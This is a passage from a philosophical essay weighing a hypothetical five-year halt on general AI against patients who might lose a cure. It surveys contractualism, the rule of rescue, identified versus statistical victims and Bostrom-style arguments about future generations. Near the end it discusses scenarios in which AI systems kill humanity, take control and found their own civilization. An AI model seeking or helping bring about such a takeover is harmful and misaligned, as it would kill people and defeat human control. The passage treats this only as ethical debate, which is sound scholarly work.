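A policy can be in everyone's interest when it starts and still do something terrible to a few people later. In one of Frick's examples, a doctor holds a lottery among 100 paraplegic children and then performs fatal experiments on the ten losers. He uses what he learns to cure the other 90. If the children are willing to accept a 10% risk of death for a 90% chance of a cure, the plan is in every child's interest before the draw. Frick thinks the plan is clearly wrong, and he rules it out with his decomposition test, which requires that each voluntary act in a plan be justifiable to each person when someone performs it. The experiments fail this test because nobody could justify them to the ten children after the lottery.

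Steuwer uses the test to explain a wartime story, which he says may not be authentic. Pilots at an Allied air base had only a one in four chance of surviving their missions. Under an alternative plan, half of them would have flown one-way missions with heavier bombs and too little fuel to return, while the other half stayed behind. Each pilot's chance of survival before the selection would have risen to one in two, but the pilots refused. The plan was better for everyone until an officer had to send a particular man to certain death.

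A five-year halt is also a series of acts, because officials have to keep enforcing it. Suppose that in the third year a woman learns that she has pancreatic cancer and asks the government to let work on general AI resume. The government can't just answer that the halt was in her interest when it began. It has to compare what she would lose from the remaining two years with what healthy people would gain. She may not have much to lose, since general AI would need time to find a treatment and doctors would need time to test it. If her chance of being saved by resuming work has fallen to 0.3%, and the remaining two years would reduce catastrophe risk by 0.4 percentage points, the government can justify continuing the halt. A halt may therefore be easier to justify near its end than at the beginning, when people with slower diseases could still gain a great deal from general AI.

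Rüger doubts that the test saves the ex ante version from inconsistency. Frick rejects the lottery because we can foresee that we would be unwilling to carry out its last step. But anyone who gives a million children the risky vaccine can also foresee that, once the names of the dead are known, the theory would favor having used the safe one. The only difference is that the vaccine case requires no further action after the injections. Frick has replied that a right choice need not become regrettable once the victims are known, because the uncertainty was morally important when we made it.

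### Complaints about harm and about risk

Suikkanen tries to combine the two versions. On his view, people judge a policy by how their lives turn out under it, and they may also object to the risks it made them live with. If someone plays Russian roulette on you, you have a complaint about the risk even if the gun doesn't fire, and a further complaint about your death if it does.

Suikkanen uses this to explain both mine cases. When there are only 100 other miners, Gareth can object both that he died and that others broke an implicit promise to help people in urgent need, so his complaint is stronger than that of a miner who dies in a later accident. When there are a million, a rule of always rescuing Gareth would expose everyone to a serious danger throughout their lives. Each of the 20,000 who die could object to that danger as well as to dying, and he thinks these complaints together could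 outweigh Gareth's.

Applied to the halt, this view counts a complaint that the other ex post views leave out. If there is no halt and no catastrophe, everyone can still object to having lived with an extra one-percentage-point risk of dying. But in Suikkanen's cases somebody suffers serious harm whichever option is chosen. Without the halt, there is a 99 in 100 chance that no catastrophe harms anyone, and a healthy person could then complain only about the risk. A patient who died for lack of a cure could object both to her death and to the loss of her chance of survival.

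Suikkanen doesn't say how much a complaint about risk should weigh. He regards this as an advantage, because some version of his theory will match the right answers, whatever they turn out to be. But for the same reason, his theory can't settle a case where we don't already know the answer. Still, it would be odd to think that living with a danger that never materialized is worse than dying, so most versions of his view would probably favor the patient.

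## Rescue, blocked aid and imposed risk

Frick's argument for the patient compares her loss with every other person's. Many people would help her first for the simpler reason that she is dying and we know it. The bioethicist Albert Jonsen gave this thought its usual name, the rule of rescue, in *Bentham in a box* (1986). Health officials were then learning to compare treatments by their costs and effects, and Jonsen saw their methods as a copy of the utilitarian Jeremy Bentham's plan for calculating happiness. He contrasted these methods with the feeling that imminent death "demands that we rescue the doomed". We throw a rope to a drowning man without asking whether the money spent on the rope would save more people elsewhere.

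### A rescue without a rope

*The rule of rescue* (2003) describes the rule as an imperative people feel to save identifiable individuals from avoidable death. It is hard to apply to the patient in the five-year halt, because her death is not avoidable today. In 1987 a seven-year-old boy with leukemia, Coby Howard, died after Oregon's Medicaid program refused to pay for a bone marrow transplant. The case was on television, and the public was outraged. Surgeons already knew how to do the transplant, so the state was refusing a rescue it could have bought. Nobody can buy the patient's cure, because general AI would first have to exist, then find the treatment, and then get it through trials before she died.

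The rule's defenders could reply that rescuers often act on poor odds. A coast guard searches for a missing sailor even when he has probably drowned. That seems right, so a 2% chance is not too small to matter. But the searchers have boats and know how to search, and they stop when the search starts to endanger other people.

Rulli and Millum (2014), in *Rescuing the duty to rescue*, argue that the rule of rescue is indefensible as a moral principle, even for treatments that exist. They conclude that in practice "identifiable" means that a victim's need is salient, which is a fact about our psychology and gives no reason to favor her. Identifiability can't depend on knowing who she is, because we should pull a drowning stranger out of a pond. It can't depend on seeing her up close either, since people who want to limit the duty to identifiable victims don't usually think that it obliges visitors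 to Calcutta to help every malnourished child they pass. The rule therefore doesn't track what matters most for AI, which is how much a patient would lose from a halt. A patient who testifies before Congress is just as salient with a 0.3% chance of a cure as with a 23% chance, so people would feel just as strongly about helping her even if a halt took almost nothing from her.

In place of the rule, Rulli and Millum propose a duty of easy rescue for institutions such as governments. A government should give priority to people in urgent need when it can help them at fairly low cost, but above some cost it should stop, out of fairness to everyone else with a claim on its help. This duty doesn't cover the patient, because her rescue is improbable and, by the stipulated numbers, attempting it would raise everyone else's risk of death by a percentage point. Rulli and Millum also discuss a man who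 could save a child on a railroad track by pushing his expensive sports car in front of the train, and many people think he must. He would be giving up his own car, whereas with general AI much of the risk would fall on people who were not doing the rescuing.

They do accept that some professionals owe more to the people in their care. A heart surgeon may perform an expensive transplant even if the money would save more lives through better sanitation. So the patient's oncologist could reasonably lobby against a halt, and a legislator, who also represents healthy people, could reasonably vote for one.

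*Explaining rule of rescue obligations in healthcare allocation* also denies that identifiability explains the duty. Instead, it gives priority to people at high risk of dying early, on the principle that everyone should get a fair share of life. I find this more plausible. It would favor a dying child over even the best-known 80-year-old patient. But it also gives weight to the healthy child, who would die early in a catastrophe.

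### Concentrated and spread risk

The patient's risk is concentrated whether or not anyone can see her. Daniels thinks that concentration can matter morally in itself, but according to Stefánsson, he allows it only to break ties. If rescuing the trapped miner and improving the mine's safety would save equally many lives, we may rescue the miner. If the safety work would save slightly more, we should do that. Such a tie-breaker could help a patient only if the expected deaths with and without a halt were almost equal, and on the stipulated numbers they are far apart.

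In *Reasonable Disagreement about Identified vs. Statistical Victims*, Daniels (2012) says he first thought that the preference for identified victims had no moral force. Arguments on both sides then persuaded him that reasonable people can disagree about it, which leaves the question of how a government should choose when its citizens disagree. That question applies to the halt, because even someone who gives the patient no extra weight has to live under the same policy as people who do.

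The philosopher Nir Eyal, another editor of *Identified Versus Statistical Lives*, doubts that spreading risk achieves anything. He imagines a power station operator during the Blitz who notices one streetlamp still lit. German pilots will probably bomb the house beside it. The operator can switch the lamp off at considerable expense, but the city is so densely built that the bombs will then hit another house. Eyal asks why anyone should pay just to move the danger. Stefánsson defends paying but grants that many people will find this hard to accept.

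Letting work on general AI continue looks worse than switching off the lamp, because it would slightly lower the risk to the patient while adding a larger total risk for everyone else. Someone who sees no reason to pay money to even out a fixed amount of risk has even less reason to increase the amount.

Statistical victims also differ in how predictable their deaths are. Lipsitch, Evans and Cotton-Barratt (2016), in *Underprotection of Unpredictable Statistical Lives Compared to Predictable Ones*, argue that people usually take more care over deaths whose number they can predict than over deaths that depend on an improbable event. Road deaths are predictable in this sense, and deaths in an AI catastrophe are not. The patients' loss is also unpredictable, even though 2% of a large group sounds like a steady number, because their prospects all depend on how useful general AI turns out to be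 for medicine. If it is equally likely to be useless or to cure 4% of them, the average is 2%, but the true figure will be either zero or 4%. Officials who treat the patients' loss as certain and the catastrophe as speculative overlook this uncertainty.

### The value of a small chance

Stefánsson gives the patient's claim more weight than a tie-breaker. On his view, the same increase in the chance of survival does more moral good for someone whose chance is low than for someone whose chance is already high, much as a pair of shoes does more for someone with none. He illustrates this by taking the square root of each person's chance and adding up the results. Rescuing the trapped miner raises his chance from 0 to 1, a gain of 1. Raising 100 other miners from an 80% chance to 81% adds only 0.56 in total, so the rescue comes first. If the safety work would instead raise 10 million miners from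 80% to 90%, the gain is more than 540,000, and the safety work comes first. Unlike Frick, Stefánsson can reach both verdicts with one principle.

The same calculation works for the halt. Suppose that 310 million people will die during the five years if there is a halt, and that each would have a 2% chance of survival without one. Suppose also that the halt lowers everyone else's risk of dying in a catastrophe from 5% to 4%, and that they face no other risks. The table gives the results in millions, where saving one person from certain death counts as 1. The second row uses a gentler curve, which raises each chance to the power of 0.9.

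| How extra chances lose value | Patients' loss from the halt, 2% chance of a cure | Patients' loss, 0.3% chance | Everyone else's gain from the halt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Square root | 43.8 | 17.0 | 39.4 |
| Gentler curve | 9.2 | 1.7 | 69.5 |

With the square root and a 2% chance, the comparison narrowly favors the patients, although everyone else outnumbers them by about 25 to one. In every other case it favors the halt by a wide margin. Stefánsson uses the square root only as an illustration and doesn't say how steep the true curve is, so his view can't settle the case until someone specifies the steepness.

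The narrow result in the patients' favor also depends on counting all 310 million as already doomed. Stefánsson means objective chances, which don't depend on diagnosis, so a woman with an undetected fatal tumor counts. A man who will die in a car crash in the fourth year probably doesn't, because his death is not yet settled. If only half of the 310 million are already doomed, the patients' side of the comparison falls by nearly half and the result favors the halt.

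A higher risk of catastrophe would also strengthen the case for the halt. Stefánsson thinks the case for favoring identified people is weaker in a poor country where everybody faces a high risk of death, because an extra chance of survival is worth more to everyone there. If the halt lowered the risk from 50% to 49%, the gain to everyone else would be about 54 million, which outweighs the patients even with the square root.

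Taken one at a time, though, patients have strong claims on the steep curve. If a patient has only a 0.3% chance of a cure, losing it still counts for more than ten times as much as a healthy person's one-point gain. This is the only argument here that gives someone who is very unlikely to be cured more weight, point for point, than someone with better odds. It does so because the square root rises very fast just above zero, which has odd results elsewhere. Stefánsson accepts that giving a million doomed people a one-in-a-million chance each is better than saving one doomed person almost for certain. With the square root it is 1,000 times better, though either choice saves about one life on average. With the gentler curve it is about four times better, but the patient with a 0.3% chance then has a weaker claim than the healthy person.

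His view has another awkward result. Suppose four people are in one sinking lifeboat and one is in another, and rescuers can reach only one boat. Under the square root, they should draw lots, with about a 94% chance of saving the four. The government should likewise draw lots over the halt, with roughly a 69% chance of halting, so that patients keep some hope. Few people would want to decide the matter that way. As a repair, Stefánsson suggests that extra chances may become more valuable again close to certainty. Raising someone from 99% to 100% would then count for more than raising someone else from 59% to 60%. If the risk of catastrophe were 1% and a halt removed it, the repair would add weight to the healthy side.

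Stefánsson also sets aside whether deaths are worse when many people die together, which matters more for AI than for mines. Adding up individual chances gives no extra weight to such disasters, and he says in a note that the value of avoiding them may need weighing separately. Anyone who thinks it is worse for everyone to die at once than for the same number to die separately has a further reason for the halt.

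### Duties to people nobody can point to

The philosopher Caspar Hare's *Obligations to Merely Statistical People* (2012) starts from the idea that some duties are owed to someone. If I ignore your SOS, I do wrong, and I wrong you in particular. If I skip a safety measure and one more person in a city dies, but there is no fact about who would have lived, the victim is merely statistical and it is hard to say whom I wronged. Skipping the measure still seems wrong, though one could conclude that I owed nobody anything. Stefánsson counts Hare among those who find some reason to favor identified people, but adds that Hare does not try to justify saving them instead of a greater number.

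If duties owed to particular people are the strongest, the case for a halt is stronger than it first appears. There may be no fact about which two in every hundred patients general AI would have cured, in which case a government that imposed a halt would not have wronged any two in particular. Everyone alive would be a victim of a catastrophe, so there would be no such doubt about whom it wronged. These victims are statistical only in the sense that the catastrophe may never happen. They could be wronged even though none would survive to complain.

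Hare (2016), in *Should we wish well to all?*, argues that when you deal with one person, it is fine to do what is best for her given the odds. Dealing with a group can amount to dealing with many individuals, so he concludes that you should do what is best for everybody in expectation. The halt isn't best for everybody, because patients lose their 2%. But a government could try to fund enough narrow AI and ordinary research to restore that 2%. If it succeeded, Hare's principle would favor the whole package, and patients would have little left to object to.

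Hare argues partly against theories based on how people's lives turn out rather than on their prospects. In Stefánsson's example of the disagreement, a coin toss decides which of two people, Ann or Bob, ends up better off under either of two policies. Under the first policy, one gets a well-being of 39 and the other 60. Under the second, one gets 30 and the other 70. Each of them expects slightly more from the second policy, 50 instead of 49.5, so Hare would choose it. Someone who gives priority to whoever ends up worse off would choose the first.

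The legal scholar Matthew Adler takes the opposite side from Hare. His *Social Welfare Functions and Health Policy* describes a method that gives every person a number for their lifetime well-being in each possible outcome. A utilitarian adds up the numbers. A prioritarian first adjusts them so that the same gain in well-being counts for more the worse a person's life goes, and then adds them up. In *Matthew D. Adler*, a review of one of Adler's books, Voorhoeve (2013) summarizes its core idea as choosing the policy with the highest expected total of these adjusted numbers. Adler's *Risk, Death, and Well-Being* (2025) applies this approach to government rules on deadly risks and defends both the utilitarian version and the prioritarian version based on final outcomes.

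The method does not record whether anyone knows a victim's name or how concentrated her risk was. Stefánsson lists Adler's *Welfarism, Equity, and the Choice Between Statistical and Identified Victims* (2015) among the works in which only the expected number of lives saved matters. That is a little too simple, because Adler's numbers also reflect how long and how good each life is.

Age therefore matters more here than in a plain count of years. Suppose well-being is just the number of years someone lives, and the curve is the square root. In the earlier comparison by years, a 40-year-old patient who would live to 80 if cured had slightly more at stake than a healthy 5-year-old. Now the child has about 28% more at stake than the patient, because a life that ends at 5 is much worse than one that ends at 40. An 80-year-old patient has about an eighth as much at stake as the child. A dying 5-year-old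 still has twice as much at stake as the healthy one if her chance of a cure is 2%. If that chance is below 1%, she has less at stake than the healthy child, even if many people have seen her photograph. Adler's method also adds everyone's stakes together, so the healthy majority would outweigh even the dying children.

### Stopping a cure

So far a death has counted the same whether someone caused it or failed to prevent it. Weinrib (1980), in *The Case for a Duty to Rescue*, explains that courts in English-speaking countries have long treated these differently. The law forbids inflicting harm but does not require a rescue unless the rescuer has some special relationship with the person in danger. Most people accept some moral version of this distinction, even if they think the law is too lenient toward a bystander who lets a child drown.

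A halt is hard to classify. It makes nobody ill, but it differs from declining to fund research because the government would be forcing other people to stop.

In the online replies to Bostrom's 2026 paper on when to develop superintelligence, commenters disagreed about whether delaying a cure harms the patients it would have saved. One who favors faster AI wrote that if he got cancer and someone had stopped the cure from being developed in time, that person would have harmed him, whatever they preferred to call it. Another answered that a patient can sue the factory whose pollution caused the cancer, but not a scientist for retiring a year before finding the cure or an agency for refusing a grant. The first replied that a pause is more like holding a gun to a surgeon's head, because he saw a difference between choosing not to contribute and using force to block those who would.

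His opponent agreed that the patient on the operating table is harmed, but denied that force explains why, since a surgeon who walks out mid-operation also harms the patient. He argued that forcing a scientist to retire wrongs the scientist but not the people whom the scientist's later discoveries might have helped. He did not deny that the patients' deaths would be bad for them. He objected to the word "harm" because it implies that the regulator is responsible for deaths that disease causes, and so that supporters of regulation must give a stronger justification than they owe. He preferred to speak of a cost in lives, and noted that Bostrom seems to do the same.

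The appeal to lawsuits is weak, since courts also excuse the bystander at the pond. The surgeon case is a better guide. Someone on an operating table depends on an operation that has begun and will probably work, while someone hoping for a cure from general AI depends on a discovery that may never come. In some cases between these two, force does seem to harm patients. If a gang kidnapped a team of scientists the week before they finished a cure, the patients would have a serious grievance, as well as the scientists. So how close and how likely the help was seems to matter a great deal, which weakens the complaint of a patient who is unlikely to be cured. The more likely general AI was to cure her in time, the more a halt resembles the kidnapping, but if the chance was 2%, the halt is closer to the refused grant.

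If general AI had already produced a drug and patients were taking it in a trial, a halt that stopped the trial would be like the surgeon stopping the operation. A government could avoid this by halting the development of new systems while letting existing treatments continue.

The commenter who favored speed conceded that his case depends largely on the risk being low, and this concession matters more than the choice of word. Suppose an ambulance is taking a dying woman to a hospital that has a 2% chance of saving her. The only road crosses a square, and driving through it at speed would give each person there a 1% chance of being killed. If a police officer stops the driver by force and the woman dies, he has blocked aid, but hardly anyone would say that he killed her. Even if only one man were in the square, many people would think that the driver should slow down, although the woman's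 chance of being saved is twice the man's chance of being killed.

If that is right, imposing a risk counts for more than withholding an equal chance of rescue, which can change whose complaint is larger. The patient's complaint against the halt was twice as large as the healthy person's complaint against going ahead, so the healthy person has the larger complaint if imposing a risk is more than twice as bad as blocking the same amount of help. Against a patient with a 23% chance of a cure, imposing a risk would have to be more than 23 times as bad. The distinction therefore supports a halt most strongly when medical progress from general AI is doubtful.

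An opponent of the halt can apply the same distinction to the government, which merely lets companies impose a risk if it doesn't halt but actively takes away the patient's chance if it does. But governments and police officers, unlike the bystander, have a special relationship to the public that gives them a duty to protect people from dangers that others create. A government that allowed a factory to poison a river could not excuse itself by pointing out that the factory did the poisoning. And when the government stops someone from imposing a risk that he had no right to impose, it's doubtful that it wrongs the people who would have benefited.

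### Consent to the risk

Whether companies have a right to impose the risk depends partly on consent. The 8 billion people who would face a catastrophe have not agreed to it. But drivers also don't ask pedestrians for consent, and requiring everyone's agreement to every risk would end road transport and most of medicine. Patients have not agreed to a halt either, though consent seems less important when a government fails to help someone than when a company endangers her.

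We usually excuse risks that are small, or that also benefit the people exposed to them, as when drivers endanger each other but nearly all gain from roads. A 1% chance of death is not small, but healthy people would benefit from general AI too. Whether they gain enough depends on when the cures come. During the five years of the halt, the average healthy person's chance of being saved falls by less than a tenth of a percentage point, far less than the one-point risk she avoids. If Amodei is right that the cures would arrive over five to ten years, a 70-year-old might gain more than a percentage point from going ahead and have good reason to accept the risk. A 20-year-old could wait another decade for the same cures, so he would have good reason to refuse.

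A vote could settle the matter between patients and potential catastrophe victims, as votes settle speed limits, and this would give the risk some legitimacy inside one country. But the companies leading the work on general AI are mostly American, and people in Nigeria or Indonesia would face the same catastrophe without having had a vote. They could consent only through whatever their governments can negotiate.

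## Catastrophe victims who are not yet born

Nigerians and Indonesians could at least tell their governments whether they accept the risk of an AI catastrophe, but nobody can ask a child who will be born in eight years, though the catastrophe might kill her too. If it kills everyone, the children she would have had will never exist.

A catastrophe would therefore kill people alive today, kill future children (people born between now and the catastrophe), and prevent later generations from existing. The number of future children killed depends on when the catastrophe comes. The table is based on 130 million births a year, roughly the current number, and on the simplifying assumption that the 62 million people who die each year all come from those alive today.

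| Catastrophe comes in | People alive now whom it kills | Future children whom it kills | Future children's share of deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 7.7 billion | 0.65 billion | 8% |
| 10 years | 7.4 billion | 1.3 billion | 15% |
| 20 years | 6.8 billion | 2.6 billion | 28% |

Future generations could far outnumber the people alive today. *Longtermism and aggregation* (Curran, 2025) cites an estimate by the philosophers Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill that, on a very conservative calculation, we should expect at least 100 trillion future people. That is more than 12,000 for every person alive now, so if future people count as much as present people, the numbers of patients and healthy people alive today hardly matter.

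### People who would never exist

*The Nonidentity Problem*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, compares an environmentally responsible policy with a reckless one. The choice of policy affects where people work and travel, and so which couples meet and when they conceive. After a few generations, different people would be alive under each policy. The responsible policy would produce a better-off population, but it probably wouldn't make any particular future person better off.

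Most people still think the reckless policy is wrong. That is a problem for the person-affecting view, which holds that a bad act must be "bad for" someone. The phrase is the philosopher Derek Parfit's, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. If the people in the polluted world have lives worth living, they can't say the responsible policy would have been better for them, because under that policy they would never have been born.

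Extinction makes the difficulty greater. People in the polluted world can complain about the air, even if philosophers doubt that anyone wronged them, but extinction leaves nobody to complain. A policy leaves someone worse off if her life goes worse than it otherwise would have, and a person who never exists has no life to compare. If never existing harmed people, every couple who decided against a third child would be harming someone, and few people believe that.

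### Arthur's ten patients

Emma Curran, a philosopher at Oxford, sets the non-identity problem aside by assuming that future people have the same kind of claim on us as living people. She argues that their claims would still usually be too weak to matter. She is criticizing longtermism, the view that we should often do whatever most improves the prospects of people in the very far future, because there will probably be so many of them.

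In Curran's main example, a philanthropist called Arthur can either treat ten patients who will certainly die without treatment and almost certainly live with it, or fund research on AI security. A country of 100 million people faces a one-in-a-million risk of a fatal AI catastrophe, and the research would halve that risk. On average this saves 50 lives, 40 more than the treatment. The 100 million are alive now, but they stand in for people in the far future, because she thinks we can rarely change any far-future person's prospects by more than a tiny amount.

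Ex ante, each patient has nearly a whole life at stake, and each member of the public has a five-in-ten-million chance of losing one. A contractualist who rejects all aggregation will pay for the treatment. But many philosophers who distrust aggregation allow some of it. They would spare ten people quadriplegia rather than save one person from death, because quadriplegia is serious enough to be "relevant" to death, whereas a late train is not. On their view, the 100 million can outweigh the ten only if a tiny risk of death is relevant to near-certain death.

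Curran takes a test from the philosopher Alex Voorhoeve. A smaller harm is relevant to a larger one only if you may let someone else suffer the larger harm to avoid suffering the smaller one yourself. Suppose Harry sees a child choking on the other side of a fairly dangerous road. If he crosses to help, there is a very small risk that a car will hit and kill him. Most people think he must cross, so his tiny risk isn't relevant to the child's death. Curran concludes that 100 million tiny risks can't add up to outweigh the ten patients.

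The ex post version, which looks at who will die and not at each person's chances, doesn't favor the research. It would if the risks were independent, since Arthur could then expect about 100 members of the public to die without the research and 50 with it. But an AI catastrophe would kill either everyone in the country or nobody. Curran therefore counts 100 million complaints against death and discounts each by 99.99995%, the chance that the research makes no difference. Arthur can be almost certain that treating the patients would not lead to anyone's death, so he can't tell them that he is letting them die to save others.

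One objection is that Curran discounts complaints too early. If we first asked whether the complaints were relevant, and only then discounted them, all 100 million would be about death and could outweigh the patients' complaints. Curran replies with the example of a man living alone on a remote island under a proposed flight path that would save many passengers time. If we judged relevance before discounting, his complaint would be about death and theirs about inconvenience, so we could never approve the route, however small the chance of a plane falling on him.

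In *Longtermism and the Complaints of Future People*, Curran admits that her results may count against contractualism and similar theories as much as against longtermism. She describes a volcano with a 0.05% chance of killing all ten million people in a city. A government could either make them safe or save Donald, a patient elsewhere who needs an expensive treatment. Surely it may deal with the volcano, but the reasoning above implies that it should treat Donald. Curran answers that governments can justify a whole program of disaster prevention. Eruptions and floods happen often enough that such a program will almost certainly save someone eventually, even if a particular project won't. She doesn't think this justification extends to catastrophes like those from AI, and it is hard to see how it could extend to extinction, which can happen only once.

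### Harry and the halt

Most of Curran's argument does not apply to the five-year halt, because the halt's stipulated effect is much larger. Lowering the risk by one percentage point is 20,000 times the reduction Arthur's donation achieves. Almost nobody would say that Harry must accept a 1% chance of dying to give a stranger a 2% chance of survival. By Voorhoeve's test, a healthy person's claim is therefore relevant to the patient's. Contractualists who let relevant claims add up would favor the halt, since healthy people outnumber the dying by about 25 to one. Contractualists who refuse all aggregation would still side with the patient, because 2% is more than 1%.

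Curran seems to accept that what matters is how much we can change the risk. When critics object that some catastrophes are quite likely, she answers that the claims are weak because we can change the risk only a little, however high it is. Someone who thinks a halt would lower the risk by one in a million can use her argument against a halt. On the stipulated figure, her argument helps patients much less.

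Her argument also supports fewer conclusions than it might seem to about people who would never exist. In the companion chapter she assumes that the size of the future population is fixed, since otherwise she would have to settle whether bringing people into existence is good, but extinction changes that size more than anything else could. If we gave later generations ordinary claims to be born, the halt would raise each person's chance of being born by one percentage point, reduced in proportion to the chance that something else wipes out humanity first. If humanity has a 90% chance of dying out before the year 3000 anyway, someone who would be born in 3000 gains a tenth of a point. That is a weak claim compared with the patient's, but it is 2,000 times as strong as the claims in Arthur's case.

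### Bednets or extinction

Rethink Priorities' *If Contractualism, Then AMF*, by Bob Fischer and an anonymous co-author, reaches a similar result by considering how unlikely any particular future person is to exist. It considers whether a contractualist should give money to prevent human extinction or to the Against Malaria Foundation (AMF), which provides bednets.

Fischer and his co-author apply the contractualist ban on aggregation to chances. In their example, Amy has a 50% chance of dying within the hour, 200 other people each have a 1% chance, and you can remove either Amy's risk or all of theirs. Helping the 200 would save two lives on average and helping Amy only half a life, but Fischer and his co-author think a contractualist should probably help Amy. They then argue that the Against Malaria Foundation improves some people's chances much more than work against extinction improves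 anyone's.

They think this is even clearer for people who don't exist yet. A man produces about two trillion sperm in his lifetime and a woman has some 350,000 eggs, so a single couple has about 700 quadrillion possible children. Each of them would almost certainly never exist even if humanity survived, so each has almost nothing to lose from extinction.

Dismissing future people's claims because each person is unlikely to exist seems to prove too much. Suppose a company buries poison that is certain to leak in 200 years and kill whoever lives above it. Each possible victim is just as unlikely to exist, so none would have a significant claim, although somebody is sure to die. The patients alive today were equally improbable 200 years ago. A future person's improbability can't be a good reason to ignore her if she will exist and we will have harmed her. The better reason to leave out later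 generations is that they won't exist if humanity dies out.

Rethink Priorities concedes that if the danger from AI to living people is high enough, and the work against it effective enough, contractualists should prefer that work to bednets. It doubts that most people should think these conditions are met, partly because people commonly assume that efforts against extinction lower the risk by about one in 10,000. The halt lowers it by 100 times as much. One commenter estimated that a bednet removes a roughly 0.3% risk of death, and later said that the average was a lot lower. By these numbers, the halt would do more for each living person than a net does for its owner. Amy also resembles the trapped miner more than the patient, because her risk is 50 times as large as anyone else's. Rethink Priorities accepts that 1,000 people with a 49% risk may outweigh one with a 50% risk, but doesn't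 say how large the gap must be before the person at greater risk must take priority.

Most of the critical replies attack the theory. One commenter imagines Mary, who will die of a rare disease unless someone spends a billion dollars on a cure. Shared among Americans, that is about $3 each, and nobody's loss of $3 compares with Mary's death. But $3 is close to the price of a bednet, so a contractualist should apparently cure Mary even if the same money spent on nets would save tens of thousands of people. In the commenter's view, the theory turns the identified-victim effect into a moral principle. Another commenter makes the same point as Horton's villain case, using an example with two missiles, only one of which you can stop. The ex ante version of the theory implies that you should stop the one that will certainly kill Bob and let the other kill 1,000 unknown people in the world's large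 cities.

Fischer calls this problem bad but not a dealbreaker. He finds it compelling that we should protect the people we know to be most vulnerable, even if the group does somewhat worse, and thinks identification matters only because it tells us who they are. He would use contractualism as one theory among several. This modest defense gives less support to a patient with a 2% chance of a cure than to Bob, whom we can certainly save.

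### Ten million years of delay

Both arguments require a person with a complaint. On an impersonal view, an outcome can be worse even if it is worse for nobody, and the main harm of extinction is then the loss of all later generations. Nick Bostrom gave a well-known version of this view in 2003. He estimated that the stars in our supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own, could support about 10²³ people, so each second of delay in settling the supercluster would mean the loss of more than ten trillion possible lives.

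Bostrom concluded that safety matters far more than speed, even though delaying space settlement would mean fewer future lives. If people could live in a galaxy for a billion years, a delay of ten million years would lose 1% of that time, and an extra 1% chance of extinction at the start would lose as much on average. Because galaxies last for billions of years, Bostrom held that lowering the risk of extinction by one percentage point is worth a delay of more than ten million years.

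If lowering the risk of extinction by one percentage point justifies a ten-million-year delay, a five-year halt would be worthwhile even if it lowered the risk by only one in 200 million. Critics can reply that humanity may never settle other galaxies, and Curran notes that the philosopher David Thorstad thinks the value of preventing extinction is far lower than longtermists claim. But even if humanity lasted only another million years and never grew, the halt would need to lower the risk by only one in 200,000. On this view, patients' lives count as much as anyone's, but the 310 million people who will die during the halt are too few to change the conclusion, even if general AI could save them all.

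The conclusion depends heavily on counting people who would otherwise never exist. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) considers only existing people and finds that they often have reason to accept considerable risk to get superintelligence sooner. In the online discussion of the paper, Bostrom says he wouldn't endorse this perspective all things considered, though it may be one part of a more plausible view.

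Émile Torres, a philosopher who has written a history of ideas about human extinction, distinguishes the process of going extinct from the state of being extinct. A catastrophe could kill ten billion people in a world of 11 billion, leaving one billion survivors, or in a world of ten billion, leaving none. People who care only about the process of going extinct will say that the two catastrophes are equally bad, while people who also count the loss of later generations will say that the one without survivors is far worse.

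In 2025, Torres and D. M. Kellis asked what these views would mean for doctors. If only the process of going extinct matters, the usual goals of medicine need little change, since they concern people who exist. If the loss of later generations matters most, much of the health workforce should perhaps stop treating patients and work on humanity's survival. Doctors might even feel bound to keep people from using contraception if a falling population threatened the species. Torres and Kellis are not convinced that being extinct would be bad in itself, but they expect going extinct to involve enormous suffering and early death, so they want health professionals to do more to prevent it. A doctor who accepts their argument can support a halt for the same reason she treats patients, which is to prevent suffering and early death.

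### A world that AI inherits

Even someone with an impersonal view might doubt that Bostrom's argument applies to AI. Barnett (2026), in *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating AI*, points out that an asteroid could leave a planet without intelligent life, whereas AI systems that killed everyone would presumably survive and might build a civilization that spreads through space. Barnett calls this a "catastrophe of replacement". He says it would be a disaster for the eight billion people alive now, but the vast future that Bostrom had in mind could still happen with different inhabitants. So he thinks we should weigh the danger to living people against the benefits to them, which would also be enormous, because an AI capable of killing everyone would be capable of great advances in medicine.

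Denkenberger replies that Barnett's objection works only if a future run by AI would be almost exactly as good as one run by humans. With so much at stake, a difference of one part in a billion would still be huge. Barnett answers that preventing an AI takeover now may only postpone it, gaining us just a little more time under human control. Denkenberger thinks humans probably will lose control eventually, but says Barnett needs this to be certain, since even a small chance of keeping control for good would matter enormously. This seems right if we accept Bostrom's method of multiplying tiny chances by vast numbers, though someone who distrusts it doesn't need Barnett's objection.

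Other replies question whether an AI civilization would follow human extinction. Toby Tremlett points out that people might use AI to make a biological weapon that kills everyone before AI can maintain itself, in which case the AI would stop when the power plants failed. Dylan Richardson thinks AI minds might be nothing like ours, perhaps with only brief flashes of experience, and doubts they would found a civilization. Barnett is also selective about what we can predict. He says we know almost nothing about the effects of policy over billions of years, yet he considers it likely that AI systems would replace us with a civilization of their own.

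Barnett accepts that some delay could be worthwhile for living people. He would delay AI by a year to lower the risk of extinction by ten percentage points, but not by a decade to lower it by one. The five-year halt lowers the risk by a fifth of a point per year of delay. That is twice the rate he rejects and a fiftieth of the rate he accepts, so he would probably oppose it.

His reason is that nearly a billion people whom AI might have saved would die during the decade. But at 62 million deaths a year, only 620 million people would die in that time from all causes, including accidents. Even allowing for an aging population, he must be assuming that AI would save nearly everyone almost immediately. If each person had a 2% chance of being saved, the loss would be about 12 million lives. He would not expect narrow AI to make up for the loss, because he thinks tools like AlphaFold will do much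 less for health than general-purpose systems, whose usefulness he considers inseparable from their danger.

### When later generations don't count

If we leave out later generations, the case for the halt depends on its benefits to people alive now and to future children. Each person alive now avoids a one-percentage-point risk of death, and the comparison of complaints relied only on that. Future children strengthen the case. If the catastrophe would come in ten years, reducing its probability by one percentage point would prevent about 13 million deaths among them on average, in addition to about 74 million among people alive now. They also lose little by waiting, since a girl born in the third year of the halt is unlikely to need a cure from general AI before it arrives, unless she falls seriously ill as a child.

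The non-identity problem may also seem to exclude from consideration a girl who is conceived in the third year without a halt and dies in a catastrophe at the age of five. A halt would change people's jobs and daily routines, and a slight change in when a couple conceives will usually produce a different child, so she might never have existed under the halt. If her five years were happy, someone with a strict person-affecting view would say that the halt would not have been better for her.

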